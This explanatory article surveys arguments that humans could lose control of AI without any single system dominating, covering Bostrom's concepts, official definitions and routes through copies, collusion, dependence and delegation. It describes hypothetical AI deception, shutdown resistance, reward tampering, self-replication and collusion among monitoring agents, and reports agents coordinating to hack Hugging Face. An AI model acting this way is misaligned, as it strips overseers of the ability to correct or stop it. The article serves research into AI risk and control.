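# How humans could lose control of AI without any single system gaining a decisive strategic advantage

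## What decisive strategic advantage and loss of control mean

In AI safety research, loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people could regain control only by making extreme sacrifices or could not regain it at all. In the classical argument for this danger, a single AI system becomes far more intelligent than any human, gains enough power to dominate the world, and uses that power for goals nobody meant it to have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the best-known version of the argument, calls this degree of power a decisive strategic advantage.

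Many machine learning scientists think that humans could lose control of AI without any one system gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell argued this with co-authors in 2024. The two accounts differ most over whether people could take control back. A system that dominates the world can stop them from doing so. If no system dominates, people might still be able to switch AI systems off, retrain them or do without them, so anyone who expects a lasting loss of control has to explain what would prevent this.

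### Bostrom's two terms

In his 2014 book on superintelligence (machine intelligence far beyond the human level), Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The holder need not be a machine. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, argues that it implicitly treats the world as a contest whose players may be human beings, governments, emulated brains (human minds copied into software) or computers. The advantage depends on the gap between one player and everyone else, so a brilliant AI system would not give its owner a decisive strategic advantage if a rival owned one nearly as good.

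The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could set up a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would all qualify. Bostrom would also call a world a singleton if all advanced individuals or cultures in it came to accept the same basic values, because he would count them together as one agency. By the same reasoning, a large population of AI systems with the same goals might amount to a singleton even if none of them held a decisive strategic advantage.

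An actor with a decisive strategic advantage may not use it to form a singleton. Bostrom's example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. It may have had a decisive military advantage, or the means to get one, and in theory it could have threatened or destroyed every rival nuclear programme, but it did not. Human organisations hold back for many reasons, including aversion to risk, moral rules and the fear that fellow conspirators will turn on one another. Bostrom doubts that these would restrain an AI system that acts as a single unified agent.

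In the classical argument, decisive strategic advantage and loss of control are the last steps of a sequence. An AI system becomes good enough at AI research to improve its own design, the improved version is better at making further improvements, and its intelligence grows at an accelerating rate. Bostrom calls this an intelligence explosion. In his simplest model, the rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving the system, so a system that supplies all the effort itself grows exponentially as long as the difficulty stays constant. This speed turns a modest head start into a commanding lead. Bostrom imagines a project six months ahead of its nearest rival. Its AI system takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence.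 The rival is then still three months away from the nine-month point, and the leader can use that time to disable its competitors and establish a singleton. *Don't Fear the Reaper* presents the argument as numbered propositions: machine intelligence is easy to improve, so an explosion follows; the explosion brings a decisive strategic advantage; and the system that holds the advantage determines the fate of humanity.

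Bostrom's conclusion depended on how quickly AI climbed to superintelligence. If the climb took many years or decades, he thought it highly likely that several projects would be making it at the same time, and perhaps none would ever get far enough ahead to dictate to the others. A loss of control without a decisive strategic advantage would have to happen in a world like that.

Such a world has some means of repair that a singleton lacks. Bostrom listed several for when a single state goes wrong: competitors overtake it, other states intervene, some of its people emigrate, and more successful societies serve as a model for reform. These corrections are much less certain to work against AI systems that every country uses at once, since there might be no unaffected society left to overtake the others or serve as a model.

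### The official definitions of loss of control

Bostrom coined his terms for an argument about the far future. Scientific panels and regulators have defined loss of control for more immediate purposes, such as deciding what researchers should study and what companies should test.

The most widely supported definition of loss of control is in the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that governments started after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) apply the term to scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. General-purpose systems, such as today's chatbots and AI agents, can perform a wide variety of tasks. The definition doesn't mention superintelligence or world domination, and the words "one or more" allow for many systems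 with no leader among them.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, a literature review by Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), includes two older definitions. One comes from the 2025 edition of the safety report, and the other from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which treats loss of control as a systemic risk that the companies it covers must assess and mitigate. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew up after a conference that May, contains another.

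| Document | What people lose | Prospect of regaining it | Kinds covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2025 | Anyone's control over one or more general-purpose AI systems | No clear path | Active and passive |
| EU Code of Practice | The ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No condition | Open, though most of the listed causes are active, such as deception and self-replication |
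| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Anyone's control over one or more general-purpose AI systems | Extremely costly or impossible | Active only, in its chapter on loss of control |
| Singapore Consensus 2026 | Human control over advanced AI systems | No clear path | Active and passive |

The wordings are not fully independent, because Bengio chairs the safety report and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, and Russell has a role in both.

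The Code treats recovery differently from the other definitions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, point out that a loss of control in the Code's sense need not be irreversible. If an operator could not shut a model down for one afternoon, that would meet the Code's description. It would count under the 2026 safety report only if regaining control had been extremely costly. The phrase "no clear path" differs from both because it describes what people can see at the time. They might see no way to regain control in the first week and find an easy one in the second.

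Definitions of loss of control also differ on how capable the AI has to be. The definition in the 2025 version of the Singapore Consensus, which Stix and colleagues quote, included advanced AI systems "such as AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that does most cognitive work as well as humans). The 2026 version has no such example. Some researchers reserve "loss of control" for superintelligence, while Russell has written only of a "sufficiently capable machine". The less capable the AI has to be, the less a loss of control has to resemble the rise of Bostrom's single leader.

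### Active and passive loss of control

In an active loss of control, AI systems themselves undermine human control. They might hide what they do, produce false information, disable monitoring or resist shutdown. Most researchers who worry about this are thinking of misaligned systems, whose behaviour or goals conflict with what developers, users or society intend. But Bengio and colleagues note in the safety report that a person could also instruct a system to undermine control.

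In a passive loss of control, people come to rely on AI so widely, for decisions and other important functions, that they can no longer direct it, even though no system works against anyone. Suppose the operator of a country's power grid lets AI systems balance supply and demand for fifteen years and does not replace its human dispatchers when they retire. The systems still obey every command, but nobody on the staff knows which commands would keep the power on, so in practice nobody can overrule them.

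Barrett and colleagues found that researchers also distinguish losses of control by speed. Some describe a "decisive" loss, an overt and quick takeover, and others an "accumulative" one, in which threats and vulnerabilities build up until some event triggers the loss. A slow loss of control isn't necessarily passive, since a misaligned system could spend years spreading hidden copies of itself. A passive loss can also be quick, since a government could hand a whole ministry's casework to AI in a single budget round.

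The chapter on loss of control in the 2026 safety report covers only the active kind. Bengio and colleagues say so in a footnote and refer readers to their chapter on human autonomy, which partly discusses similar scenarios. That chapter deals mostly with individuals' thinking skills, their tendency to trust automated outputs and their emotional attachment to chatbots, rather than with whether a ministry or a bank could still run without AI.

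Because of this restriction, the report's main finding on loss of control is evidence only about the active kind. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, such as evading oversight, executing long-term plans and blocking countermeasures, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. A passive loss requires systems good enough that people stop wanting to do the work themselves, but it doesn't require any of these capabilities. The Singapore Consensus, published in July, contains a similar judgement, that control-undermining capabilities were growing but still insufficient for a loss of control. This too is evidence only about active loss.

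### What people could undo, and at what cost

The 2026 definition includes both cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" and cases where it is "impossible", but these are very different futures. In the first, people can still choose to regain control, perhaps by shutting down data centres, rebuilding computer networks from scratch or going without AI services for months. A loss of control is irreversible only if people have no way to undo it that they could bear.

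Whether people can bear the consequences of switching off an AI model depends on practical circumstances. Switching off a model in a laboratory would disrupt almost nothing, but if hospitals, banks and food distributors had come to depend on the same model, switching it off might kill people. At some level of dependence, no government would order the shutdown. So a loss of control could begin as a harmful but reversible problem and become irreversible without any change in the AI system itself.

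Stix and colleagues draw the line in a related but narrower way. They took twelve scenarios from the literature and placed them on two axes: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Economic impact served as a rough proxy. Three degrees came out of this:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
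- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, potentially at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and human extinction is the example given.

The scheme helps distinguish a damaging loss of control from a permanent one, but it ties permanence to the most extreme harm. It has no obvious place for a world in which humans survive, perhaps in comfort, but never regain control. Arguments about dependence and delegation are mostly about this outcome. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because they considered it too uncertain for their method.

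An ordinary malfunction belongs at the mild end. Bengio and colleagues describe an early version of a leading chatbot that produced threats to blackmail and hack a user. It was misaligned in the sense that nobody had intended such output, but the developer had not lost control, because it could still change or withdraw the system. A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 blurs this difference by defining loss of control to include a system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, that definition covers a chatbot that ignores a rule about which topics to discuss. We could learn little from frequent "loss of control" in this broad sense about whether anyone could lose control of AI permanently.

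A seizure of power by a small group of humans is a separate danger, which Bostrom's concept covers but the official definitions of loss of control do not. Bostrom considered the case of a state, an elite group or an individual that gains a decisive technological advantage and uses it to harm the rest of humanity. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought in which advanced AI gives its owner new weapons and other technologies, and with them a decisive strategic advantage. The safety report's definition requires AI systems to be outside anyone's control, but here control has passed to fewer people and the AI does what they want. To the people excluded, the result might feel much the same as loss of control, and their chances of recovery might be no better.

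A power grab can also turn into a loss of control over time. A group might order its AI systems to evade every outside authority and later find that it cannot restrain them either, partly because of the instructions it gave.

### Four routes without a dominant system

Four routes recur in arguments that people could lose control of AI even if no single system has a decisive strategic advantage. Copies and persuasion lead mainly to an active loss of control, while dependence and delegation lead mainly to a passive one.

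Developers and users can run a very large number of identical copies of one AI model. If these copies pursued the same unwanted goal, they might together be able to override humans, although none of them could do so alone. AI systems that lack power of their own could also persuade or manipulate people into giving them money, access or protection from shutdown. As firms and states replace human work with AI, they could become too dependent on it to switch it off, and people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government. Kulveit and co-authors named this process gradual disempowerment in 2025. Managers, officials and private individuals could also delegate one decision after another to AI, each time for a sensible reason, until nobody had the knowledge or the authority to take the decisions back.

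## The scientists' argument, premise by premise

Bengio, Hinton and Russell set out their joint case in the journal *Science* in May 2024, with 22 co-authors. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, devote most of their short consensus paper to what governments and companies should do. Only a few paragraphs explain how people could lose control of AI. The argument in them has four premises and a conclusion:

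1. Companies are building autonomous AI systems, which pursue goals and act in the world. Within this decade or the next, such systems may outperform people in many critical domains.
2. Some of these systems may pursue goals that nobody wanted, or that only a malicious person wanted.
3. To advance those goals, the systems could win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers, form alliances with people and other AI systems, and copy themselves to servers around the world. If they did this skilfully enough, people would find it difficult to intervene.
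4. Separately, competition may force companies, governments and armed forces to give AI systems critical roles and to cut back on human checks. The systems would then have influence without having sought it.
5. Therefore, without sufficient caution, people may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems.

The scientists give two reasons why well-meaning developers might build systems with unintended goals. Developers train a system by rewarding it, and the reward usually captures only part of what they want. A company that rewarded a customer-service system for every complaint it closed might get a system that closes complaints without solving them. Training data also leave out many situations, so a system can behave well in training but pursue a different goal in a new situation. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call the first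 failure goal misspecification and the second goal misgeneralisation. They also worry about reward tampering, in which a system takes over the mechanism that rewards it. Such a system would have a reason to resist being shut down, because its rewards would end. Where tampering is feasible, they argue, combining it with self-preservation is the best strategy for a system that maximises reward.

The *Science* paper argues that people might fail to contain an AI system with unwanted goals. Computer worms have long been able to spread and avoid detection, and AI systems could go further. They already write a substantial share of the world's code, and future systems could plant security flaws in it and exploit them later to enter the software behind banks, supply chains and governments.

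None of the premises requires one AI system to get ahead of the others, and the scientists don't compare any single system's strength with everyone else's. But they assume that the systems would act "with sufficient skill". In Bostrom's argument, people cannot stop the AI system because it has a decisive strategic advantage. The scientists' argument has to rely on skill instead, and they don't say how much would be sufficient.

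### Which premises need a misaligned system

The *Science* paper contains two arguments with the same conclusion. In one, misaligned systems seek influence and people cannot stop them. In the other, people give influence to AI systems because anyone who refuses falls behind. Bengio and colleagues describe this influence as "freely handed over", which is true only in the sense that the AI systems do nothing to get it. The phrase is a little misleading, since the same paragraph describes organisations that might be forced to hand it over.

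If engineers learned to build AI systems that reliably did what their operators wanted, the argument about influence-seeking would apply only to systems with malicious operators. But a shipping company would still have to choose between paying people to check its AI system's decisions and matching the prices of a rival that had stopped checking. If instead a treaty ended the race between companies and between states, they would be under less pressure to hand over decisions, but a misaligned system could still copy itself out of a laboratory.

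Competition alone does not explain why the outcome would be catastrophic. The scientists list harms including large-scale cybercrime, social manipulation and, at worst, human extinction, and obedient systems wouldn't set out to cause any of these unless someone told them to. Something else has to go wrong, such as a small error in a system's goals that nobody notices because people no longer check its work. The arguments from competition and misalignment are therefore strongest together, because a misaligned system that already runs a ministry's purchasing does not have to acquire money or win anyone's trust.

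### From "difficult to intervene" to "irreversible"

The step to irreversibility is the weakest part of the 2024 argument. The paragraph on influence-seeking ends by claiming that people would find it difficult to intervene, and the paragraph on competition ends with AI systems in critical social roles. The next sentence states that people may lose control irreversibly and that human intervention would be ineffective, but the paper gives no further reason for this.

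An irreversible loss is one that nobody could undo at any later time, by any method anybody might find. Calling a loss irreversible is therefore a stronger claim than saying that intervention would be difficult at a particular time. For example, a large forest fire can be impossible to stop for weeks and still burn out.

The comparison with computer worms has the same gap. A worm can survive for years on machines nobody has cleaned. In a narrow sense, people have irreversibly lost control of it, but they still run the internet. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the forerunner of today's safety report, an irreversible loss of control of some AI systems is not necessarily catastrophic. To be catastrophic, it would have to involve so many systems, or such important ones, that people could no longer steer events.

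In his 2023 blog post *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio comes closer to supplying the missing reasons when he answers the objection that people could simply unplug a dangerous system. Drawing on an overview by Oliver Sourbut, he writes that a system might gain power too quickly or too subtly for anyone to react. Because software is easy to copy, there might be no single machine to unplug. The system might also replicate itself or release things that replicate, such as computer viruses or biological weapons. And people who depended on its services might resist unplugging it. Bengio claims only that these obstacles would make unplugging harder. To establish irreversibility, he would have to show that they grow faster than people's ability to overcome them.

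In 2025 Bengio, Cohen and colleagues made the more modest claim that researchers have identified scenarios in which people irreversibly lose control, and that nobody has shown these scenarios to be impossible. They put the burden of proof on anyone who expects people to recover, based on the precautionary principle, which calls for great caution when a possible harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown. The principle may be a good enough reason to regulate AI, but it doesn't help estimate how likely people would be to regain control.

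### What Bengio, Russell and Hinton each rely on

The joint paper combines ideas that its best-known authors had developed separately. Bengio's argument in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, another 2023 blog post, concerns a single system. He assumes that machines can reach human-level intelligence, because the brain is a biological machine. He also assumes that a computer able to learn as well as a human would surpass humans, since it could read far more and pool its experience with copies of itself. Researchers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so someone could build a superintelligent system that pursues its own. If those goals did not strictly include humanity's well-being, the system would be "potentially rogue", meaning that it could catastrophically harm a large fraction of people.

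One such system would be enough, and Bengio describes three ways it could arise. Someone who wanted to destroy humanity might build it on purpose. A system given a harmless goal might adopt a harmful subgoal to achieve it. Competition between developers might also favour increasingly autonomous systems until one put its own survival first.

Bengio considers the objection that a system capable of harm won't necessarily cause any. He replies that nobody yet knows how to align such systems well enough, and that the difference in power between the AI and humans could amplify even a slight misalignment. This difference plays much the same role in his argument as a decisive strategic advantage, although he does not use the term.

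In the *FAQ*, he breaks the risk down into four statements and invites experts to put a probability on each:

- A: Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company could afford.
- B: If A is true, someone will deliberately instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: If A is true, someone will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
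- D: Even if A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will protect us from catastrophe.

All four assume that society and its regulations stay much as they are. The approximate risk of catastrophe is then

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. With made-up values of 50% for A, 20% for B, 50% for C and 90% for D, the risk is 3%. If D falls to 50%, the risk rises to 15%. Anyone who thinks a rogue system could do lasting damage only if it were stronger than everybody else will give D a high probability, at least while no system has such a lead.

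Bengio agrees that a large and diverse set of safe AI systems of comparable intelligence should help people counter a rogue one. He worries most about a scenario where someone finds a better algorithm and the resulting system jumps far above humans or the other AI systems. This is close to Bostrom's runaway leader. But Bengio also thinks an AI system could be catastrophically dangerous without surpassing people on every front, if it could manipulate or pay them to act for it. So he thinks a commanding lead would make the danger much worse but isn't necessary for it.

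In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk given a year after the *Science* paper, Bengio (2025) said that all loss-of-control scenarios involve AI systems that seek goals. This leaves out passive loss of control, in which people come to depend on AI tools that have no goals. He added that an AI system that wanted to get rid of humanity would need to coordinate many actions over a long period, "maybe over many AIs".

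Russell moved further from the single-system case. In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on controlling AI, he treated the human race and its machines as if they were one human and one machine. In *TASRA* (2023), a classification of AI risks that affect whole societies, Critch and Russell write that this model is "not enough". They describe Bengio's post on rogue AI as a clear statement of the single-system case, and then turn to harms for which no one developer or system is responsible. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. The crash shows that AI systems can do great harm together without any of them seeking power, but people stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage.

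Hinton's public statements rest mainly on the premise that people will not be able to control things much more intelligent than themselves. In October 2023 he guessed that AI systems "will take over" (University of Toronto, *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*). He also compares people to the owner of a cute tiger cub, who should worry unless he is very sure that it won't want to kill him when it is grown (CBS News, *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*). The comparison needs a further premise, because people do control adult tigers, largely by being cleverer than they are. Hinton supplied that premise in August 2026, when he told reporters that he did not believe people could keep control of superintelligent systems by "just outthinking them" (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*).

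Hinton's remedy is to make AI systems care about people as a mother cares about her child. In October 2026 he said that humanity would be "toast" otherwise, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026). People would need this protection most if AI systems could override them and only the systems' motives prevented it. So Hinton seems to expect AI to gain something like a decisive advantage, but he doesn't say in these statements whether one system would hold it or many would share it.

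Hinton's probabilities do not settle that question either. CBS News reports his estimate of 10% to 20% as the risk that AI takes control from humans, while Egan reports it as the risk that AI wipes out humanity. In November 2026, Hinton passed on a warning from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems deciding what happens on Earth in place of humans, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026). Thousands of systems with no leader could bring about a takeover in this sense.

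The most recent joint statement, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), returns to the intelligence explosion. It shares seven authors with the 2024 paper, including Hinton and Bengio but not Russell. It argues that as AI systems take over AI research, people lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. Misaligned systems could then corrupt the development of their successors, or escape and form persistent networks that are difficult to contain. The paper discusses decisive leads separately, as part of the erosion of checks on power, and its example is a state that turns a modest military lead into a decisive one. In this paper, unlike in Bostrom's argument, an explosion could lead to either a loss of control or a decisive lead without the other.

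| Source | Route to loss of control | Could one system suffice? | Decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, post on rogue AI, 2023 | A superintelligent system has a harmful goal, by design or by accident | Yes | Not named, but the system is far more powerful than humans |
| Bengio, FAQ, 2023 | The same, with copies and dependence as obstacles to unplugging | Yes | Not required, but his most feared scenario comes close to one |
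| Critch and Russell, 2023 | Competing companies hand over control step by step | Not in their main story | They reject the assumption that a single misaligned system must be the cause |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | Misaligned systems seek influence, and people also hand it over | Left open | Not a stated condition |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2025 | Misaligned systems protect themselves and their rewards | Yes ("one or more") | Not a stated condition |
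| Hinton, talks and interviews, 2023–2026 | AI systems become much more intelligent than people | Left open | Not a stated condition, but his remedy seems to presuppose one |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | People lose oversight of automated AI research, and AI systems escape | Left open, but they describe networks of agents | A separate danger, mainly from states |

Of these authors, only Critch and Russell directly reject the idea that societal-scale harm must come from a single misaligned system. Bengio's *FAQ* makes the weaker claim that an AI system need not surpass people at everything to be dangerous. The other authors don't mention a decisive advantage. They may think that premise false, unnecessary, or too obvious to state, so we cannot infer from the *Science* paper that all 25 of its authors think people could lose control to AI systems that are individually weak.

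The phrase "without a decisive strategic advantage" could mean that nobody ever holds such an advantage, that AI systems hold one only as a group, or that one appears only after people have lost control.

### If nobody ever holds an advantage

In a hypothetical group of trading countries, ports, tax offices and courts run on AI systems from dozens of suppliers. The systems follow their instructions and have no goals of their own. If they all failed at once, people would have a very bad year and then manage by hand. But any country that went back to human staff alone would lose trade to its neighbours, so none does. Ministers approve whatever the systems recommend because nobody left in the ministries can judge it. No AI system could dominate anyone, alone or with other systems, but people have still passively lost control.

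The argument depends most on the premise that the countries cannot agree to stop. Taking back control together would mean one bad year, which they could surely bear, so the loss of control would last only as long as they failed to cooperate. Governments have sometimes cooperated under similar pressure. Bengio suggests that the fear of nuclear war probably moved the United States and the Soviet Union to negotiate their arms treaties.

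The loss of control would look much more permanent if going back to life without AI meant mass starvation instead of a bad year. But then AI systems that had goals and could act together could threaten everyone by stopping work, which would give them a decisive advantage. The more people depend on AI, the harder it is to argue that nobody has such an advantage. This doesn't apply to AI that has no goals, just as a city can depend completely on its sewers without the sewers gaining any advantage over it.

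### If AI systems hold one only together

AI systems have a collective advantage if they can override humans together but none could do so alone. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes systems that could take over by coordinating from systems whose uncoordinated grabs for power would add up to a takeover.

Suppose a very capable AI agent defends a country's computer networks, and people can no longer follow what it does. They assign three other agents from different companies to watch it. None of the four could defeat the other three, so no single agent can take over. But all four together could defeat the humans, who understand none of them. Carlsmith thinks a situation like this is more likely than one in which a single system could take over, partly because people will need powerful AI systems to restrain other powerful ones.

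He also points out that the agents may be unable to coordinate, for example because they have no unmonitored way to communicate. This may be hard to guarantee. Chan and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This shows that isolation can fail, though overriding humanity would be far harder than hacking one company.

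Agents that never communicate could together do enough damage for humans to lose control. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an agent escapes from a laboratory and copies itself across server farms in one country, and another agent later does the same in a second country without knowing about the first. People have time to deal with the first escape if the second comes six months later, but they may contain neither if the two are a few days apart. A war, a natural disaster or a visible first attempt could prompt many agents to try to seize power at about the same time.

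AI systems could have a collective advantage without humans losing control. Carlsmith notes that no human today could take over the world without the help of others. But some large groups of people may already have something like a collective advantage, at least within a country. Most armies could overthrow their government but usually don't. The argument therefore depends most on the premise that many AI systems would act against humans together, or at about the same time. Bostrom would count AI systems with the same values as one agency, so he might say that they have an ordinary decisive strategic advantage. By that count, humans would have lost control to an agency with a decisive advantage, even though no single system was dominant.

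### If the advantage comes last

Humans could also lose control before any system gains a decisive advantage, the reverse of Bostrom's sequence. Critch and Russell tell a story in which companies adopt AI software that helps managers and eventually replaces them. Companies that keep human workers cannot match the prices of automated competitors, and almost all of them automate or close. Automated firms in materials, construction, freight, utilities and precision manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, forming a "production web" that can keep running without outside inputs.

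For years the web makes people richer, and no company in it could dominate the world. But auditors can no longer work out how the companies operate, and even the boards cannot tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the facilities are too widespread, secure and necessary to stop. The web then has an advantage over humanity that it lacked when people began to lose control. A government watching only for a single dominant AI system would have missed the loss of control.

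Critch and Russell attribute the failure to people's inability to agree on when and how much to slow the automation down. This is the most important premise, because at first a joint decision would have been enough to stop the process. They call the change irreversible, but in the best of their endings people do regain control, through a shutdown followed by decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine.

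The scientists writing in *Science* could complete their argument by supposing that AI systems gain a decisive advantage late. Loss of control would be hard to reverse at first, and would become irreversible once the systems had enough power to block every further attempt to intervene. The argument would then end where Bostrom's does, with AI that nobody can stop, but people would first have had a period, perhaps of years, in which they could still have intervened.

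## Many copies of one AI system

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights during training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can then run as many copies of the model as the hardware allows, and every copy starts with everything the model has learned. Training a hundred more surgeons takes more than ten years, but a company with enough hardware can start a hundred more copies of a model within minutes.

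The copies would have to act together to override people, and having identical weights does not guarantee that they would. They would also need to run on hardware that people could not, or would not, switch off.

### Speed and survival

Copies could work faster than people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects powerful AI systems to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that the physical world and slow software may hold them back. For example, a copy that designs an experiment in four minutes may still have to wait three weeks for cells to grow.

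Copies can also outlast the machines they run on. In the abstract of his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, Hinton calls digital systems immortal because they survive the total destruction of their hardware as long as a record of their connection strengths (the weights) exists somewhere. However, this record preserves only the weights. It does nothing until a person or a program loads it onto a working computer, and a running copy's unfinished work is lost with its machine unless there is a backup.

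Being identical also has disadvantages for the copies. If developers find a dangerous flaw in one copy, the others probably have it too, and the developers can replace the weights of every copy they run with a corrected or older version.

### Hinton's account of shared learning

Hinton puts particular weight on the way copies can learn from one another. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, contrasts digital computers with analogue hardware that makes use of the quirks of its own components. What such hardware has learned dies with it, unless a younger machine first learns to mimic the older one's outputs. Hinton compares this to education, which he calls slow and painful. Digital computers can all run exactly the same model, so they have a much quicker method. He described it step by step in an interview, an extract of which appears in CEOInterviews'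 *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*:

1. People make many copies of a model and run them on different hardware.
2. Each copy receives different data.
3. Each copy calculates how its weights should change to absorb the data it received.
4. The copies exchange these proposed changes, and all of them apply the average.

Suppose one of the weights is 0.50 in two copies. From its own data, the first copy calculates that the weight should rise by 0.04, and the second calculates that it should fall by 0.02. The average change is +0.01, so both copies set the weight to 0.51. They do the same for every other weight and then move on to new data. After each round the copies are still identical, and each has learned from data that only the other received. This works because a given weight has the same function in every copy. No two brains are wired the same way, so a surgeon could not give a trainee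 her skill by passing on the strengths of her neural connections, even if she knew them.

Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections share something like a trillion bits in each exchange. Bengio makes the same argument in his *FAQ* and says that people communicating through language manage only a few bits a second. At five bits a second, a person would need more than 6,000 years to pass on a trillion bits. Hinton thinks this sharing is one reason large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

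But counting bits exaggerates the advantage. A single round of averaging only slightly changes what a model can do, and training takes many rounds. A nurse who tells a colleague that a patient is allergic to penicillin passes on very few bits, but they may prevent a dangerous mistake.

Copies average their weight changes during training, but developers usually fix the weights before they release a model. The agents that customers then use mostly share text and files. If one copy discovers why a company's billing software keeps failing, the others will not know unless they can read a note about it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 shared what they found through messages and files. Sharing text still gives copies an advantage over people, because they can read a long report in seconds. But a copy can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and it has to reread its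 notes whenever it starts afresh.

Developers can later train a model on records of what its copies did, so the next version benefits from all their experience. But the developers choose when to do this and which records to use. To pool their skills secretly by Hinton's method, copies would need access to their own weights and to training hardware. They are most likely to have both if a company lets AI systems run its AI research, which is the situation Chan and colleagues worry about.

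### How many copies could run

The hardware used to train a large model can later run a great many copies of it. Two rules of thumb give a rough estimate of how many. Let N be the number of weights, also called parameters, in the model, and D the number of tokens in its training data, where tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

- Producing one token takes about 2N operations, because the computer performs one multiplication and one addition for each weight.
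- Training takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND in total. The computer first processes the token, which takes 2N, and then works out how every weight should change, which takes about 4N.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The hardware then performs

6N × 15 trillion ÷ 8.64 million ≈ 10.4 million × N operations per second.

Dividing by 2N gives about 5.2 million tokens per second. If each copy produces 50 tokens per second, the hardware can run about 104,000 copies at once.

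The size of a model doesn't affect how many copies its training hardware can run. A model with ten times as many weights needs ten times as much hardware to train on the same data in 100 days, and that hardware can run just as many copies of the larger model. The number of copies depends only on how much data the developer used, how long the training took and how fast each copy runs. At 50 tokens per second, a copy writes more than ten times as fast as most people speak, and it can keep working overnight.

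The estimate leaves out several factors that would lower it. Chips usually work less efficiently when they produce text than when they train a model, because they spend more time waiting for data from memory. An agent also has to read, and may process thousands of tokens of documents for every hundred it writes. Long texts need extra memory and operations that the 2N rule doesn't count.

Other omitted factors would raise the estimate. Agents often wait for other software, so the same chips could serve more of them. A large developer also owns more hardware than it uses for one training run. Amodei expects the resources used to train a powerful model to be enough to run millions of copies of it, given the cluster sizes he projects for about 2027.

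The calculation also doesn't show how much useful work the copies could do. A hundred thousand engineers have different training and can catch one another's mistakes, whereas copies with the same weights tend to make the same ones. The ten-thousandth copy therefore adds less than the ten-thousandth engineer, at least on problems that need a fresh idea. This difference matters less for work that divides into many separate pieces, such as searching a large program for security flaws.

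### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems only as capable as humans could defeat humanity if there were enough copies to give them more workers and more resources than humans had. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he finds the classical argument about superintelligence plausible but unnecessary.

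His estimate uses figures from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 operations and that running it takes 10^14 operations per second. At that rate, 10^30 operations would run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

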